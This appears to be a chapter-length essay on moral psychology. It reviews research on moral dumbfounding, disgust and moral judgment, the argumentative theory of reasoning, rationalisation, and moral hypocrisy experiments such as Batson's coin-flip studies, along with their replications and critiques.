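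The further test for harm, by contrast, is too strict. Someone can object to risking a close family relationship for one night's novelty without objecting to rugby, so it isn't surprising that only one person in the second study passed. The measure may also exaggerate dumbfounding, because participants who said they had a reason had to type it out. A tired participant could save effort by saying that she couldn't think of one.

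Nearly all this research used Western participants. Royzman and colleagues expected dumbfounding to be even harder to find in more traditional societies, where people accept a wider range of moral reasons, such as impurity or disrespect for authority. But in *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found dumbfounded responses in Chinese and Indian samples and in a mixed sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Dumbfounding evidently isn't limited to Western students, although the dispute over what it means applies to these samples too.

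### Having a reason and being able to state it

McHugh and colleagues' results are good evidence that some people can't state a reason for a moral verdict they continue to hold, but these people may still have had one. A native English speaker knows that "a red big ball" sounds wrong but usually can't state the rule for adjective order, even though her judgments follow it. Requiring people to state a principle is therefore a poor test of whether it guided them, though it is a sensible test of whether they can explain themselves.

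A better test is to change the feature that might be people's reason and see whether their judgment changes. Researchers have done this with the risk of harm, which people can object to even if they accept that nothing bad happened. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, and Julie and Mark couldn't have known that things would turn out well. In one experiment, 329 people read a version of the story in which the two are first cousins. Some also read about three things that could have gone wrong, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The others read about three harmless differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average wrongness rating was 5.04 in the first group and 4.57 in the second.

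That is a small difference, and imagining a family's horror may have upset participants as well as informing them. But it suggests that risk affects people's verdicts, and it might do so even when they can't name it as their reason. The experiment also avoids a problem with the evidence about disbelief. As Royzman and colleagues accept, people who condemn an act may infer from its wrongness that it must have done harm. Haidt similarly suggests that opposition to abortion may lead people to believe that life begins at conception. The researchers assigned people at random to think about possible harms, so participants' earlier verdicts can't explain the difference between the groups.

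Dumbfounding also only partly fits a press-secretary account. It supports the claim that the causes of a judgment are hidden, since people can't say what led to their verdict. But a capable press secretary always has an answer, as the split-brain patient P.S. did when he immediately gave a reason for choosing the shovel. A dumbfounded student instead admits that she can't explain her verdict, which is honest but doesn't make her look good.

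### The evidence about disgust

Haidt thought that people condemned Julie and Mark because of a flash of revulsion. To test whether disgust can affect moral judgment, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt gave highly hypnotisable people a hypnotic suggestion to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read stories that each contained one of the two words, and they rated the stories with their own word as more disgusting and more morally wrong. Their 2005 paper included a story about a student representative who organises discussions and does nothing objectionable. Some participants who read their disgust word in it still condemned him, and one remarked that he seemed to be up to something.

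In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues reported that a foul smell or a filthy desk could also make people's judgments harsher, at least among those who pay close attention to their bodies. But in 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of about 50 such experiments and found an average effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. It fell to roughly zero when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Schnall, Haidt and their co-authors replied that the analysis had confirmed most of their findings, and that the effect depended on who the participants were and how the experimenter disgusted them.

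Later studies have not supported that defence. David Johnson and colleagues ran two larger replications in 2016 and found no effect of disgust, even among people who were very aware of their bodies. Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects for tastes and smells than for other sources of disgust, so the taste experiments seemed more promising. In the best known one, people who drank something bitter judged other people's conduct more harshly. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated it in 2020 across 11 samples, with more than 1,100 participants, and found no reliable effect.

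These experiments concern disgust from an unrelated source. People who read about Julie and Mark feel disgust at the act itself, which might matter more, but researchers can't easily vary it without also changing the act. In Royzman's third study, students who felt more nauseated by the story were more likely to condemn it, but this association was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for whether students believed the relationship would survive. The study had only 53 students, so it can't rule out a modest effect of disgust.

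The failure of the disgust experiments removes much of the direct evidence that feelings cause moral judgments. It doesn't refute the social intuitionist model, because Haidt counts intuition as a form of cognition and doesn't require it to involve disgust. Anna's sense that the promotion was unfair could be immediate and unexplained without making her feel sick.

### Reasoning that comes before the intuition

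The philosopher and psychologist Cordelia Fine accepts that moral judgments are often automatic, but argued in 2006 that earlier reasoning can shape them. Suppose Anna concluded, over years on hiring panels, that managers shouldn't decide on their friends' promotions. She may now object to such a promotion immediately and think of the argument only when her husband asks. An experimenter who timed her would see a quick intuition followed by post hoc reasoning, but it would be wrong to call her argument a rationalisation, because it produced the intuition.

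Fine draws on research showing that people can sometimes change their automatic prejudiced responses. Margo Monteith found that people who reject prejudice feel guilty when they notice themselves reacting in a biased way, and then respond more slowly and with less bias in similar situations. Gordon Moskowitz and colleagues found that people with a long-standing commitment to treating others equally didn't show the automatic activation of stereotypes that other people did. These findings make Fine's argument plausible, though they don't show how often people acquire their commitments through reasoning rather than from family and friends.

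Haidt's main reply to such criticism is that the reasoning it describes is rare in everyday life. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom had already argued in 2003 that people can shape their intuitions in advance, for example by choosing what to expose themselves to, and Haidt agreed that this happens, but not often. In later work with Björklund, he emphasised that reasoning plays a large role in his model when people talk to each other, because others can challenge arguments that the speaker would never have questioned.

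In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the story of Julie and Mark to test the effect of arguments on moral judgment. Some participants read a weak argument in the siblings' defence, that their making love would add to the love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that people evolved an aversion to incest because it causes birth defects, a reason that didn't apply here because the siblings used contraception. When participants answered immediately, the quality of the argument made little difference. When they had to wait two minutes, those who had read the stronger argument were more willing to accept what the siblings did than those who had read the weak one.

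Haidt discusses this result in *The Righteous Mind* and accepts that the delay gave people a chance to reason their way past their first reaction. The argument came from someone else, as his model predicts, but participants still had to evaluate it on their own. If their reasoning had worked like a press secretary, they would have defended their original judgment however long they had to think.

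## What is the giving of reasons for?

People readily defend their own judgments, but they sometimes change their minds when someone else gives a good argument. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber explain both tendencies by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments.

Mercier and Sperber use the word "reasoning" narrowly. A woman who sees her friend frown and realises that he is annoyed has made an inference, but she hasn't reasoned in their sense unless she also considers a reason for thinking so. They believe that a specialised mechanism handles reasons, and that even this mechanism works by intuition, because people simply see that one thing is a good reason for another. They define the mechanism's function as the effect that explains why it evolved. A trait can have several functions, but its design may show which matters most. Human feet, for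 example, are used for both walking and running, but their shape suits walking better.

### Why listeners want arguments

People would stop communicating if it regularly left listeners worse off, and a listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit. People therefore check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether his claim fits what they already believe, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. It protects listeners from lies, but it also leads them to reject some true and useful claims. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who is about to take subway line A when Martin tells her to take line B. She may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans, even though she trusts him no more than before.

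Martin has no use for arguments against his own advice, so the theory predicts that speakers will mostly think of arguments for their own side. Psychologists call this myside bias or confirmation bias. The theory also predicts that speakers will be lazy, because it takes less effort to try a quick argument and wait for an objection than to prepare for every objection in advance. It predicts that listeners will judge arguments more strictly than speakers do, but will still accept a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike, since otherwise they would gain little from listening.

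### Four cards, alone and in groups

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. Only about 10 per cent of people who work alone get this right, and many choose E and 4.

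People apparently pick the cards that the rule mentions. They choose E and 4 even when the rule says that a card with a vowel does not have an even number, and then they are right. Under the original rule, choosing the 4 looks like myside bias, since that card can confirm the rule but can't refute it. But Mercier and Sperber think the bias enters afterwards, when people look for reasons to keep the cards they have already picked.

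People are better at testing a rule when they want it to be false. In a 2002 experiment by Erica Dawson and colleagues, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. More than half of the participants who belonged to the group and faced a negative stereotype chose the right cards to test it, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the others.

Discussion helps even more. Mercier and Sperber put the success rate of groups at 80 per cent, citing experiments such as one by David Moshman and Molly Geil in 1998. Adopting the answer of a member who could have solved the puzzle alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If 10 per cent of people can solve it, a group of five has about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. Members of the other successful groups must have worked out the answer together. In the transcripts, most people changed their minds only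 after someone had convinced them that they were wrong. Extra effort alone is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since offering people money for correct answers generally doesn't help.

Later studies found similar benefits with other puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Mercier reports that one group member with the right answer to such a problem nearly always persuades the rest, and that discussion helped five-year-olds, Japanese students and adults in a traditional Maya community. It also helped people detect lies and forecast political events, though not as much.

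Moral disputes are more like forecasting than like Wason's puzzle, because usually neither side can prove its answer. If groups of co-workers discussed whether a manager had been fair to promote her friend, we shouldn't expect 80 per cent of them to get it right. Co-workers who already agree may even become more extreme, because they hear new arguments for their view and no challenges to it. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025), discussion works best when people disagree but have common incentives. If the manager mainly wanted to clear her name, she and a colleague who resents her would disagree but lack common incentives.

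### When the argument is one's own

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, which the success of groups doesn't show by itself. The study used a version of choice blindness. Participants solved several reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given for different answers. One of these was really the participant's own, and the experimenters told her she had given a different answer to that problem. Among those who didn't notice the trick, 56 per cent rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second. They were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

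That last detail matters because a participant might reject her own argument for another reason. If she believes she gave answer B, she may dismiss an argument for A out of loyalty to B, which would be myside bias again. But loyalty alone wouldn't make her better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

A more serious problem is who remained in the sample. According to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, about half of the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Those excluded had tended to do well on the problems. Some of the rest may have paid little attention to the problems or their own answers, and a careless person could easily reject an argument she had written carelessly.

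Argument is also worthwhile only if listeners are fair. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that people may put less effort into understanding someone they distrust, but that once they understand the argument, they will judge it as they would anyone else's. They describe an experiment that attributed equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

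Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment seems to show the opposite, since students judged evidence against their view of the death penalty more harshly. Mercier and Sperber reply that these students were mostly producing counterarguments, which the theory predicts will be one-sided, even though the experimenters had asked them to evaluate the evidence. That may be right, but the theory would be very hard to refute if every biased evaluation counted as production. A fairer test would measure people's first reaction to an argument, before they have time to think of objections. Mercier himself lists as an open question whether prior beliefs bias that first reaction.

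### From persuasion to justification

Mercier and Sperber added a second function in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). People also give reasons to justify themselves, which protects their reputations and lets others know what to expect of them. On this view, people usually reach their conclusions in some other way and find reasons for them afterwards.

Suppose a director asks the manager about the promotion months later, when nobody can reverse it. If she says that she chose the stronger candidate, he may think well of her and expect her to choose on merit next time, even though she isn't trying to persuade him to promote anyone.

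Mercier and Sperber's theory comes closest to a press-secretary account in its view of reason-giving, because they think people favour reasons that justify an action over reasons that accurately explain it. However, the mechanism that finds these reasons also evaluates other people's reasons, and can change the person's mind.

### What does the speaker gain?

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Dogramaci asks how a speaker could benefit from making other people believe whatever she already believes. Making them believe what suits her would clearly help her, but myside bias favours her existing opinions, which may be false or of no use to her if others share them. Suppose she and a listener disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. If they have the same evidence, she is as likely as he is to have misjudged it. If she has better evidence and knows it, she can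 simply tell him what it is. If she has no idea whose evidence is better, always pushing her own view will mislead him as often as it helps.

After reading a draft, Mercier replied that both people should start by assuming they are right, and rely on the listener's evaluation to sort the true beliefs from the false ones. He and Sperber had illustrated the benefit with two engineers, Ella and Dick, choosing a bridge design. Ella can argue for a suspension bridge and Dick for a cantilever bridge, and they can then judge each other's arguments. Each has to find only half of the arguments they would need if they both studied the strengths and weaknesses of both designs. Dogramaci accepts that this might avoid some duplication, but he thinks the considerations in everyday decisions are rarely so hard to find. He says that when people do miss them, the cause is usually myside bias.

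Dogramaci's weather example makes the problem look harder than it usually is. Mercier and Sperber note that most arguments are about local matters, such as whether to walk or take the bus, and that people argue for claims they benefit from having others believe. In such matters, people's opinions often follow their interests. The manager, for example, believes her friend was the stronger candidate, and she gains if her staff believe it too.

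Evidence from the psychologist Christopher Wolfe, who commented on the 2011 article, also helps to answer Dogramaci. Wolfe and a colleague assigned students a side to defend in an essay, and the students showed as much myside bias when they disagreed with that side as when they agreed. The bias therefore seems to favour whatever position a person has to defend, even if she doesn't believe it.

But Wolfe's other results are awkward for the theory. Readers found essays more convincing when the writer raised an objection and answered it, so a one-sided argument isn't always the best way to persuade. A defender of the theory could reply that people evolved to argue face to face, where they can wait for the other person to raise the objection.

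Dogramaci's objection to the justificatory function is harder to answer. He doesn't see how giving reasons could help people decide whom to trust if those reasons are often not the speaker's real ones. Perhaps a reason can be false as an explanation and still be useful as a commitment. If the manager says she promotes people on merit, her staff can remind her of it when the next post comes up, which gives her some incentive to live up to it. But this works only if people hold one another to the reasons they give. In an office where nobody dares challenge the manager, her staff would learn little from asking her why she promoted someone.

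### Reasoning with nobody listening

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people have since put it to another use, a change biologists call exaptation. His most striking example is that governments have not used nuclear weapons against their enemies since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the consequences. Repeating what had worked in past wars would not have led them to hold back. He adds that people with higher general intelligence tend to solve unfamiliar problems better, which he thinks would be strange if people were better off relying on intuition.

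In the 1970s, Evans and Wason proposed that people choose cards in the selection task unconsciously and then make up justifications for them. But Evans cites later evidence that people may hold back from choosing a card if they can't justify it. This suggests that looking for a justification can correct an intuition even when there is nobody to persuade.

Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning may well have helped individuals think, perhaps enough for this to count as one of its functions, but that its main function is still argument. They suspect that people foresee the future mostly through imagination and simulation, which they don't count as reasoning. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define reasoning. By their definition, a minister who pictures a burning city starts reasoning only when she treats the picture as a reason not to attack, though she would presumably do so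 almost at once.

Their stronger reply is that if reasoning had evolved mainly to improve private decisions, its tendency to support whatever a person already thinks would be a serious defect. Dogramaci counters that hunter-gatherers must often have faced problems alone, so unbiased private reasoning would have been valuable to them, and it is unclear why it didn't evolve.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

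Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that making up reasons after the fact can improve a person's later decisions. Habits, instincts and social norms influence people's behaviour without calculating costs and benefits, but they may still reflect useful information. A person can extract it by working out which beliefs and desires would have made her behaviour rational, and then adopting them. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because the person didn't act on those beliefs and desires but having them may help her next time.

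Suppose a woman never eats local shellfish in summer because her family never did. When a visitor asks why, she says they make people ill. That was not why she avoided them, but it may be why the custom began. She can now warn the visitor and be careful with mussels from the same bay.

We can use invented numbers to see how much she could learn from the custom. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that summer shellfish are dangerous. Her family would have adopted the custom with probability 0.6 if they are dangerous and 0.1 if they are safe. By Bayes's rule, the probability that they are dangerous, given the custom, is

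(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

The custom should therefore raise her estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, but it should not make her certain. If her family was equally likely to adopt it either way, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent, and she will learn nothing from any explanation she invents.

The manager's case depends on similar details. If she likes her friend partly because he has been reliable for years, then concluding from her choice that he was the stronger candidate may teach her something true about him. If she likes him because they share a sense of humour, the same conclusion will probably make her next promotion decision worse. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020), one of the published replies to Cushman, emphasises this danger, objecting that rationalising introduces errors into the map of the world that a person needs for planning.

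Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalisation can sometimes improve decisions by making beliefs less accurate. For example, a runner who overrates her chances might train harder. In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but think Cushman leaves it unclear whether beliefs and desires are real. If Chater is right that people have no hidden beliefs or motives to discover, they would be relying on the same kind of fiction whenever they explain their actions, even those they had thought through carefully.

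In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how much rationalisation there is to explain. The failure to replicate the effect of choice in dissonance experiments gives this doubt some support, because researchers had long treated those experiments as a leading example of people adjusting their attitudes to fit what they had done.

Altay and Mercier (2020) agree with Cushman that rationalisation is a biological adaptation, but think it evolved to manage reputation. They see no good evidence that it improves people's reasoning or decisions. In their view, rationalisations influence later behaviour because other people hold us accountable for them. If they are right, the woman who says that shellfish make people ill will avoid them at dinner with the visitor, but she may be less careful when she eats alone.

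### Telling persuasion, justification and learning apart

Mercier now combines two of these functions. In his 2025 article, he describes reasoning as having evolved for argument and for the social exchange of reasons more generally, which covers both persuading people and justifying oneself to them. In 2016, he had listed the relationship between the two as an open question.

The imagined experiment with many managers and two files could help show whether people give reasons mainly to persuade or to justify. After choosing, some managers would explain their decision to a colleague who could still overrule it, some to a director who could no longer change it but would rate their fairness, and the rest in a private note that nobody else would read. If reasons are mainly for persuasion, the managers should work hardest on the colleague and use arguments that fit what he already believes. If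 they are mainly for justification, the director should get the most careful explanation, and it should rely on widely shared standards such as merit. The difference should be greatest among managers who promoted a friend, since they would have the most to explain.

Cushman's account makes its clearest prediction about later decisions. If the managers made another promotion decision anonymously, those who had written a private note should be influenced by the reasons they had given, even though nobody could hold them to those reasons. Altay and Mercier would expect little or no influence. Strandberg found that people moved further towards reversed political answers after arguing for them, but the participants had given their arguments to an experimenter, so the finding doesn't settle which prediction is right.

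A private effect would not refute the argumentative theory outright. Mercier and Sperber expect people to prepare reasons for opinions that others might challenge, so a manager might write a careful note in case someone asks her about the promotion later. To show that people rationalise in order to learn, researchers would need evidence that people rationalise more when their behaviour contains more information. They could compare experienced managers, whose hunches about applicants have often been right, with new managers, whose hunches are little better than guesses. If the experienced managers drew more lessons from their own choices and made better decisions as a result, that would be good evidence for Cushman's account. If both groups drew the same lessons and merely became more confident, that would count against it.

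## Why do people condemn in others what they do themselves?

Suppose the manager who promoted her friend is indignant a year later when the head of sales promotes his golf partner. Kurzban thinks we should expect such hypocrisy, though he doesn't think this excuses it. In *Hypocrisy*, he argues that people have specialised systems that sometimes conflict, as when someone who wants to be healthy also wants a cheeseburger. He contrasts people with an imagined organism whose words and actions always match because a single system produces both. He applied this idea to morality in an interview for WHYY's *Brain easily accommodates hypocrisy, deceit*. On his account, one part of the manager's mind leads her to condemn people who break moral rules, while other parts lead her to do things that benefit her. Because these parts have different functions, what she condemns and what she does may not match.

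The argument is less decisive than it looks, because a single system can also say one thing and do another whenever that is useful, as liars do. A lack of coordination between modules also doesn't explain why people are harsher on others than on themselves. If it did, managers who promote strictly on merit but don't mind when colleagues favour friends would be as common as managers who do the reverse. Kurzban therefore needs to explain what condemnation is for. One of his answers is that moral rules restrain other people. In 2010 he and his colleagues argued that people who prefer committed relationships condemn recreational drugs partly because they associate drugs with promiscuity, which threatens those relationships. By the same reasoning, a manager benefits if other departments have to promote on merit and hers doesn't.

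*Modeling Morality in 3-D* distinguishes two ways that researchers measure hypocrisy. Some look for people who judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway. Others look for people who judge someone else more harshly than themselves for the same act.

### Batson's coin

The best-known experiments of the first kind come from C. Daniel Batson and colleagues. In *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), they asked female undergraduates to assign one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who didn't exist. One task offered a chance of a reward, and the other was dull. When the instructions did not mention morality, 16 of 20 students took the better task, though only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

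In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. With a fair coin, the chance of at least nine of ten flips favouring the flipper is about 1 per cent (11/1,024). In the third study, students could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and were more likely to accept her assignment when it gave them the better task.

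A student who cared only about getting the better task had no need to flip a coin, and one who cared only about fairness would have followed the result. Batson and colleagues concluded that many students wanted to appear moral while still benefiting themselves. Some of the nine flippers who got the better task presumably won it honestly. If the coin was fair and every winner kept the better task, about half the flippers would have got it without cheating. For 90 per cent to end up with it, about four-fifths of those who lost must have taken it anyway.

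In a master's thesis, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, Defever (2016) repeated the experiment with Batson's materials and a larger sample of 161 students. Of the 81 who flipped the coin, 57 (70 per cent) took the better task. That is still far more than the half expected by chance, but it implies that only about two-fifths of those who lost the flip took the better task anyway.

Some students may have been confused about what the coin committed them to, since the instructions said they could assign the tasks however they liked, or may have forgotten which side meant what. To rule out forgetting, Batson and colleagues labelled the sides in a later study, and the results were still biased. Defever also labelled the coin. When he asked students for the most moral way to assign the tasks, 72 per cent named flipping the coin or giving the other person the better task, and only two students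 named taking it themselves. The students may have been repeating the instructions, which said that most people consider a method like a coin flip the fairest. But if nearly everyone could say what fairness required, confusion about it can't explain much of the result.

### An audience or a mirror

The students flipped the coin alone and would never meet the other participant, so it isn't obvious whom they wanted to impress. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), Batson and colleagues suggested that they wanted to look moral to themselves. A student might do this by misperceiving what she had done or by not comparing it with her standards. The results with the labelled coin counted against misperception. To test the second possibility, the researchers put some students in front of a mirror, hoping they would think about themselves and so notice the discrepancy.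 Those who flipped the coin in front of the mirror took the better task half the time, as expected from a fair coin.

In a further study, a mirror had the opposite effect when nothing had drawn students' attention to moral standards beforehand. Becoming self-aware led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they behaved less morally.

Defever thought a mirror might work for a different reason, by making people feel watched. If so, more mirrors should make them fairer. He placed students in a booth with no mirror facing them, one large mirror, or the large mirror and 12 others. Among those who flipped the coin, 68 per cent took the better task with no mirror facing them, 73 per cent with one mirror and 70 per cent with all 13. In the two mirror groups combined, 38 of 53 flippers took the better task, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if they had all followed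 a fair coin. This is a serious problem for the claim that mirrors make people honest, whether through self-awareness or a feeling of being watched.

*Moral Hypocrisy: Impression Management or Self-Deception?* (2014) offers better evidence on whether hypocrites fool themselves. It used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has to accept the decision. People were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. A person who sincerely thought of herself as fair should have had no objection to a coin she couldn't fudge. Hypocrisy was also associated with valuing conformity, which the paper takes as a sign that people wanted to look good to others.

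The coin results suggest, but don't prove, that many of these hypocrites knew what they were doing. A person can prefer a private coin without realising why, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers preferred the stockings on the right.

People's opinions of their own conduct are therefore important evidence. Defever asked students to rate how morally right their method had been, from 1 to 9. Among those who took the better task, the average was 7.71 for people who had won the coin flip, 5.06 for people who had lost it and 4.32 for people who had never flipped. If those who overruled the coin had convinced themselves that they had been fair, they should have rated themselves about as highly as the winners did. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) had earlier found no support for the idea that honest winners account for the high ratings among people who flip and take the better task. Defever's result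 suggests that they do, and his video recordings let him see how the coin had landed. However, a rating near 5 does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, and some of these students may have partly persuaded themselves that they had been fair.

### Judging one's own unfairness

In 2007 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested the second kind of hypocrisy. Some of their 76 participants could give themselves an easy task and leave a long, tedious one to somebody else. Others watched a stranger take the easy task. Those who took it themselves rated the decision as fairer than did those who watched a stranger make it. The researchers also divided people into arbitrary groups and found that participants excused members of their own group as readily as themselves.

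The original findings did not replicate in a much larger study. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue"*, repeated the study online with 610 Americans. They labelled participants "overestimators" or "underestimators" of dots on a screen, then had them choose between eight minutes of spotting differences between pictures and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought members of the other group had acted as fairly as they had themselves, and only those who identified strongly with their group favoured its members.

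This failure is more striking because the analysis left out "altruists", who had given themselves the harder task. Excluding them should have made hypocrisy easier to find, because it would remove the people most likely to condemn taking the easy task from the group judging themselves but leave similar people in the group judging others.

In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans judged members of the other party more harshly than members of their own. This is evidence of partisan double standards, but it doesn't support the original result, because a Democrat who thinks a Republican has behaved unfairly may be expressing a general dislike of Republicans, without having done anything she needs to excuse.

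Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2008 experiment bears more directly on how people excuse themselves. Some participants had to remember a string of digits while judging how fair a decision had been. According to Northeastern University, where the two worked, participants without this task judged their own unfairness more leniently than other people's, but the gap disappeared among those who had to remember the digits. Valdesolo and DeSteno inferred that people first react to their own unfairness as negatively as they do to anyone else's, and that they need time and attention to explain it away.

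In *Working to Ignore Our Vice*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) suspects that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only strengthens people's rationalisations, and says he can't tell which is more common. His own studies of how ethics professors behave had already made him less optimistic.

The load result fits conscious pretence as well as it fits the idea that hypocrites sincerely persuade themselves. Lying takes effort, as Trivers points out, so a participant who thought she had been unfair but wanted the experimenter to think otherwise might also find it harder to pretend while remembering digits. To separate the two explanations, researchers could combine the load with a sham lie detector of the kind used in dissonance experiments. If people were pretending, they should judge themselves less leniently when connected to the machine, even with nothing to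 memorise.

The study closest to a replication of the load result is *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Chinese students judged imagined wrongs, some their own and some other people's. Without a load, they rated their own wrongs about half a point more acceptable on average than other people's. Memorising a mixed string of letters and digits nearly eliminated this gap. But when the researchers first put students in a bad mood with unpleasant pictures, the load widened the gap.

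These findings should be treated with caution. The load changed the gap by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect for a task that students said interfered only mildly with their reading. The study also reported that tiring people's self-control made them much more hypocritical, although a 2016 project across more than 20 laboratories had found that such tiring had almost no effect on performance in a later task. Judging an imagined wrong also differs from defending something one has done.

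### What people gain by condemning

Condemnation may protect the manager's reputation even before anyone asks about her own promotion decisions. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people take condemnation as a signal that the speaker behaves well, which they can't observe directly. In their second study, a character who condemned bad behaviour gained more moral credit than one who said she didn't engage in it. This fits with people's tendency to distrust self-praise. By criticising the head of sales, the manager can suggest that she promotes people on merit without boasting.

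The same theory explains why people dislike hypocrites. PsyPost reports that participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music if he had condemned the practice than if he had falsely denied doing it. They did not think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned an act but admitted doing it too. Admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't help. In ZME Science (2017), Jordan says honest hypocrites seemed no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. This counts against the idea that people mainly object to inconsistency or weak self-control, because an honest hypocrite shows both.

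An insincere condemnation can therefore pay, but it carries a risk. We can illustrate this by adapting the cost-benefit model that Defever applied to immoral acts. Suppose the manager gains 2 units of reputation by condemning favouritism if nobody learns about her friend, and loses 6 if they do. With a probability *p* of exposure, her expected gain is

2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 2 − 8*p*.

She benefits on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent. The numbers are invented, but if the model is right, condemning others, like exaggerating one's own merits, is most useful when the audience can't easily check. The calculation doesn't depend on whether she believes she is innocent, although believing it might make her careless about exposure.

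She could avoid the risk by saying that favouritism is sometimes acceptable. But researchers who studied such stances, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, conclude that admitting to moral nuance harms people's reputations even more than hypocrisy does. If they are right, a person who knows she may sometimes break a rule still has reason to defend it as absolute.

People may object to more than false signalling. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* compares two tobacco executives who give money anonymously, one to fight smoking and the other to fight obesity, and proposes that the first seems more hypocritical because he feels more virtuous than he deserves, even though neither gains public credit. On this view, people can object to a flattering story that someone tells only to himself.

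### Weakness of will, or a system for excuses?

Some hypocrites may believe in the rules they break but fail to live up to them. Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, studied 61 people who had chosen between earning more money and giving a stranger fewer electric shocks. At least a week later, the participants rated how blameworthy it was to choose the money in the same situations, without knowing that they had faced them before. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that those who blamed choices they tended to make themselves also reported more guilt and conflict when choosing. In the new analysis, these people were less willing to squeeze a handle hard to earn money for a stranger, but not less willing to do so for themselves. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues suggest that these people really hold their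 principles, but that what they would have to give up to help outweighs them.

The guilt is hard to reconcile with a press secretary who has excused everything. But the measure of hypocrisy is loose, because it multiplies the blame a person assigns by her own probability of doing the harm. Someone who would do it 80 per cent of the time and assigns 0.2 units of blame scores 0.16, the same as someone who would do it 20 per cent of the time and assigns 0.8. By this measure, 97 per cent of participants were hypocrites to some degree. They also never rated their own decisions, so we can't tell whether they were applying a double standard or would have blamed themselves just as much.

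Weakness of will could explain part of the coin results, if some students flipped in good faith and gave in to temptation only after losing. It doesn't explain why people in the dictator game avoided a coin whose result they couldn't fudge. Someone who wanted to be fair but doubted her willpower should have preferred that coin, because it would have removed the temptation.

Most of these experiments can't show whether a separate system makes the excuses or one mind reasons towards the conclusion it wants, because both views predict that people will be lenient with themselves and that mental load may interfere with this. The third study by Sun and colleagues is more informative. Students who asked the computer to assign the tasks at random always got mathematics problems, because the researchers had rigged the draw, but they could then report a different task. Among students in a neutral mood,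 fewer overruled the draw when they were under mental load. If an excuse-making system only defended decisions made elsewhere, keeping it busy should have changed what students said about cheating, not whether they cheated. Perhaps people are readier to cheat when they have the attention to prepare a justification, which would mean the excuse-making system helps to make the decision. Or students who had to remember a string of characters may have found it easier to copy down the task on the screen.

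## Do hidden motives explain medicine, education, charity and politics?

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson argue that people are also mistaken about their motives for going to the doctor, attending college, giving to charity and voting. They argue that hospitals, schools and other respected institutions serve these unacknowledged motives alongside their official purposes. This is a much larger claim than saying that the students who overruled Batson's coin were hiding, at most, a wish to avoid a dull task.

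In Wiblin and Harris's *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), a podcast interview, Hanson describes the method he and Simler use. For each area of life, they state the usual story about why people act as they do, collect behaviour that makes little sense if the story is true, and look for another motive that explains it better. They conclude that this other motive is stronger than people admit, though not that it is the only one. Hanson compares the usual story to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

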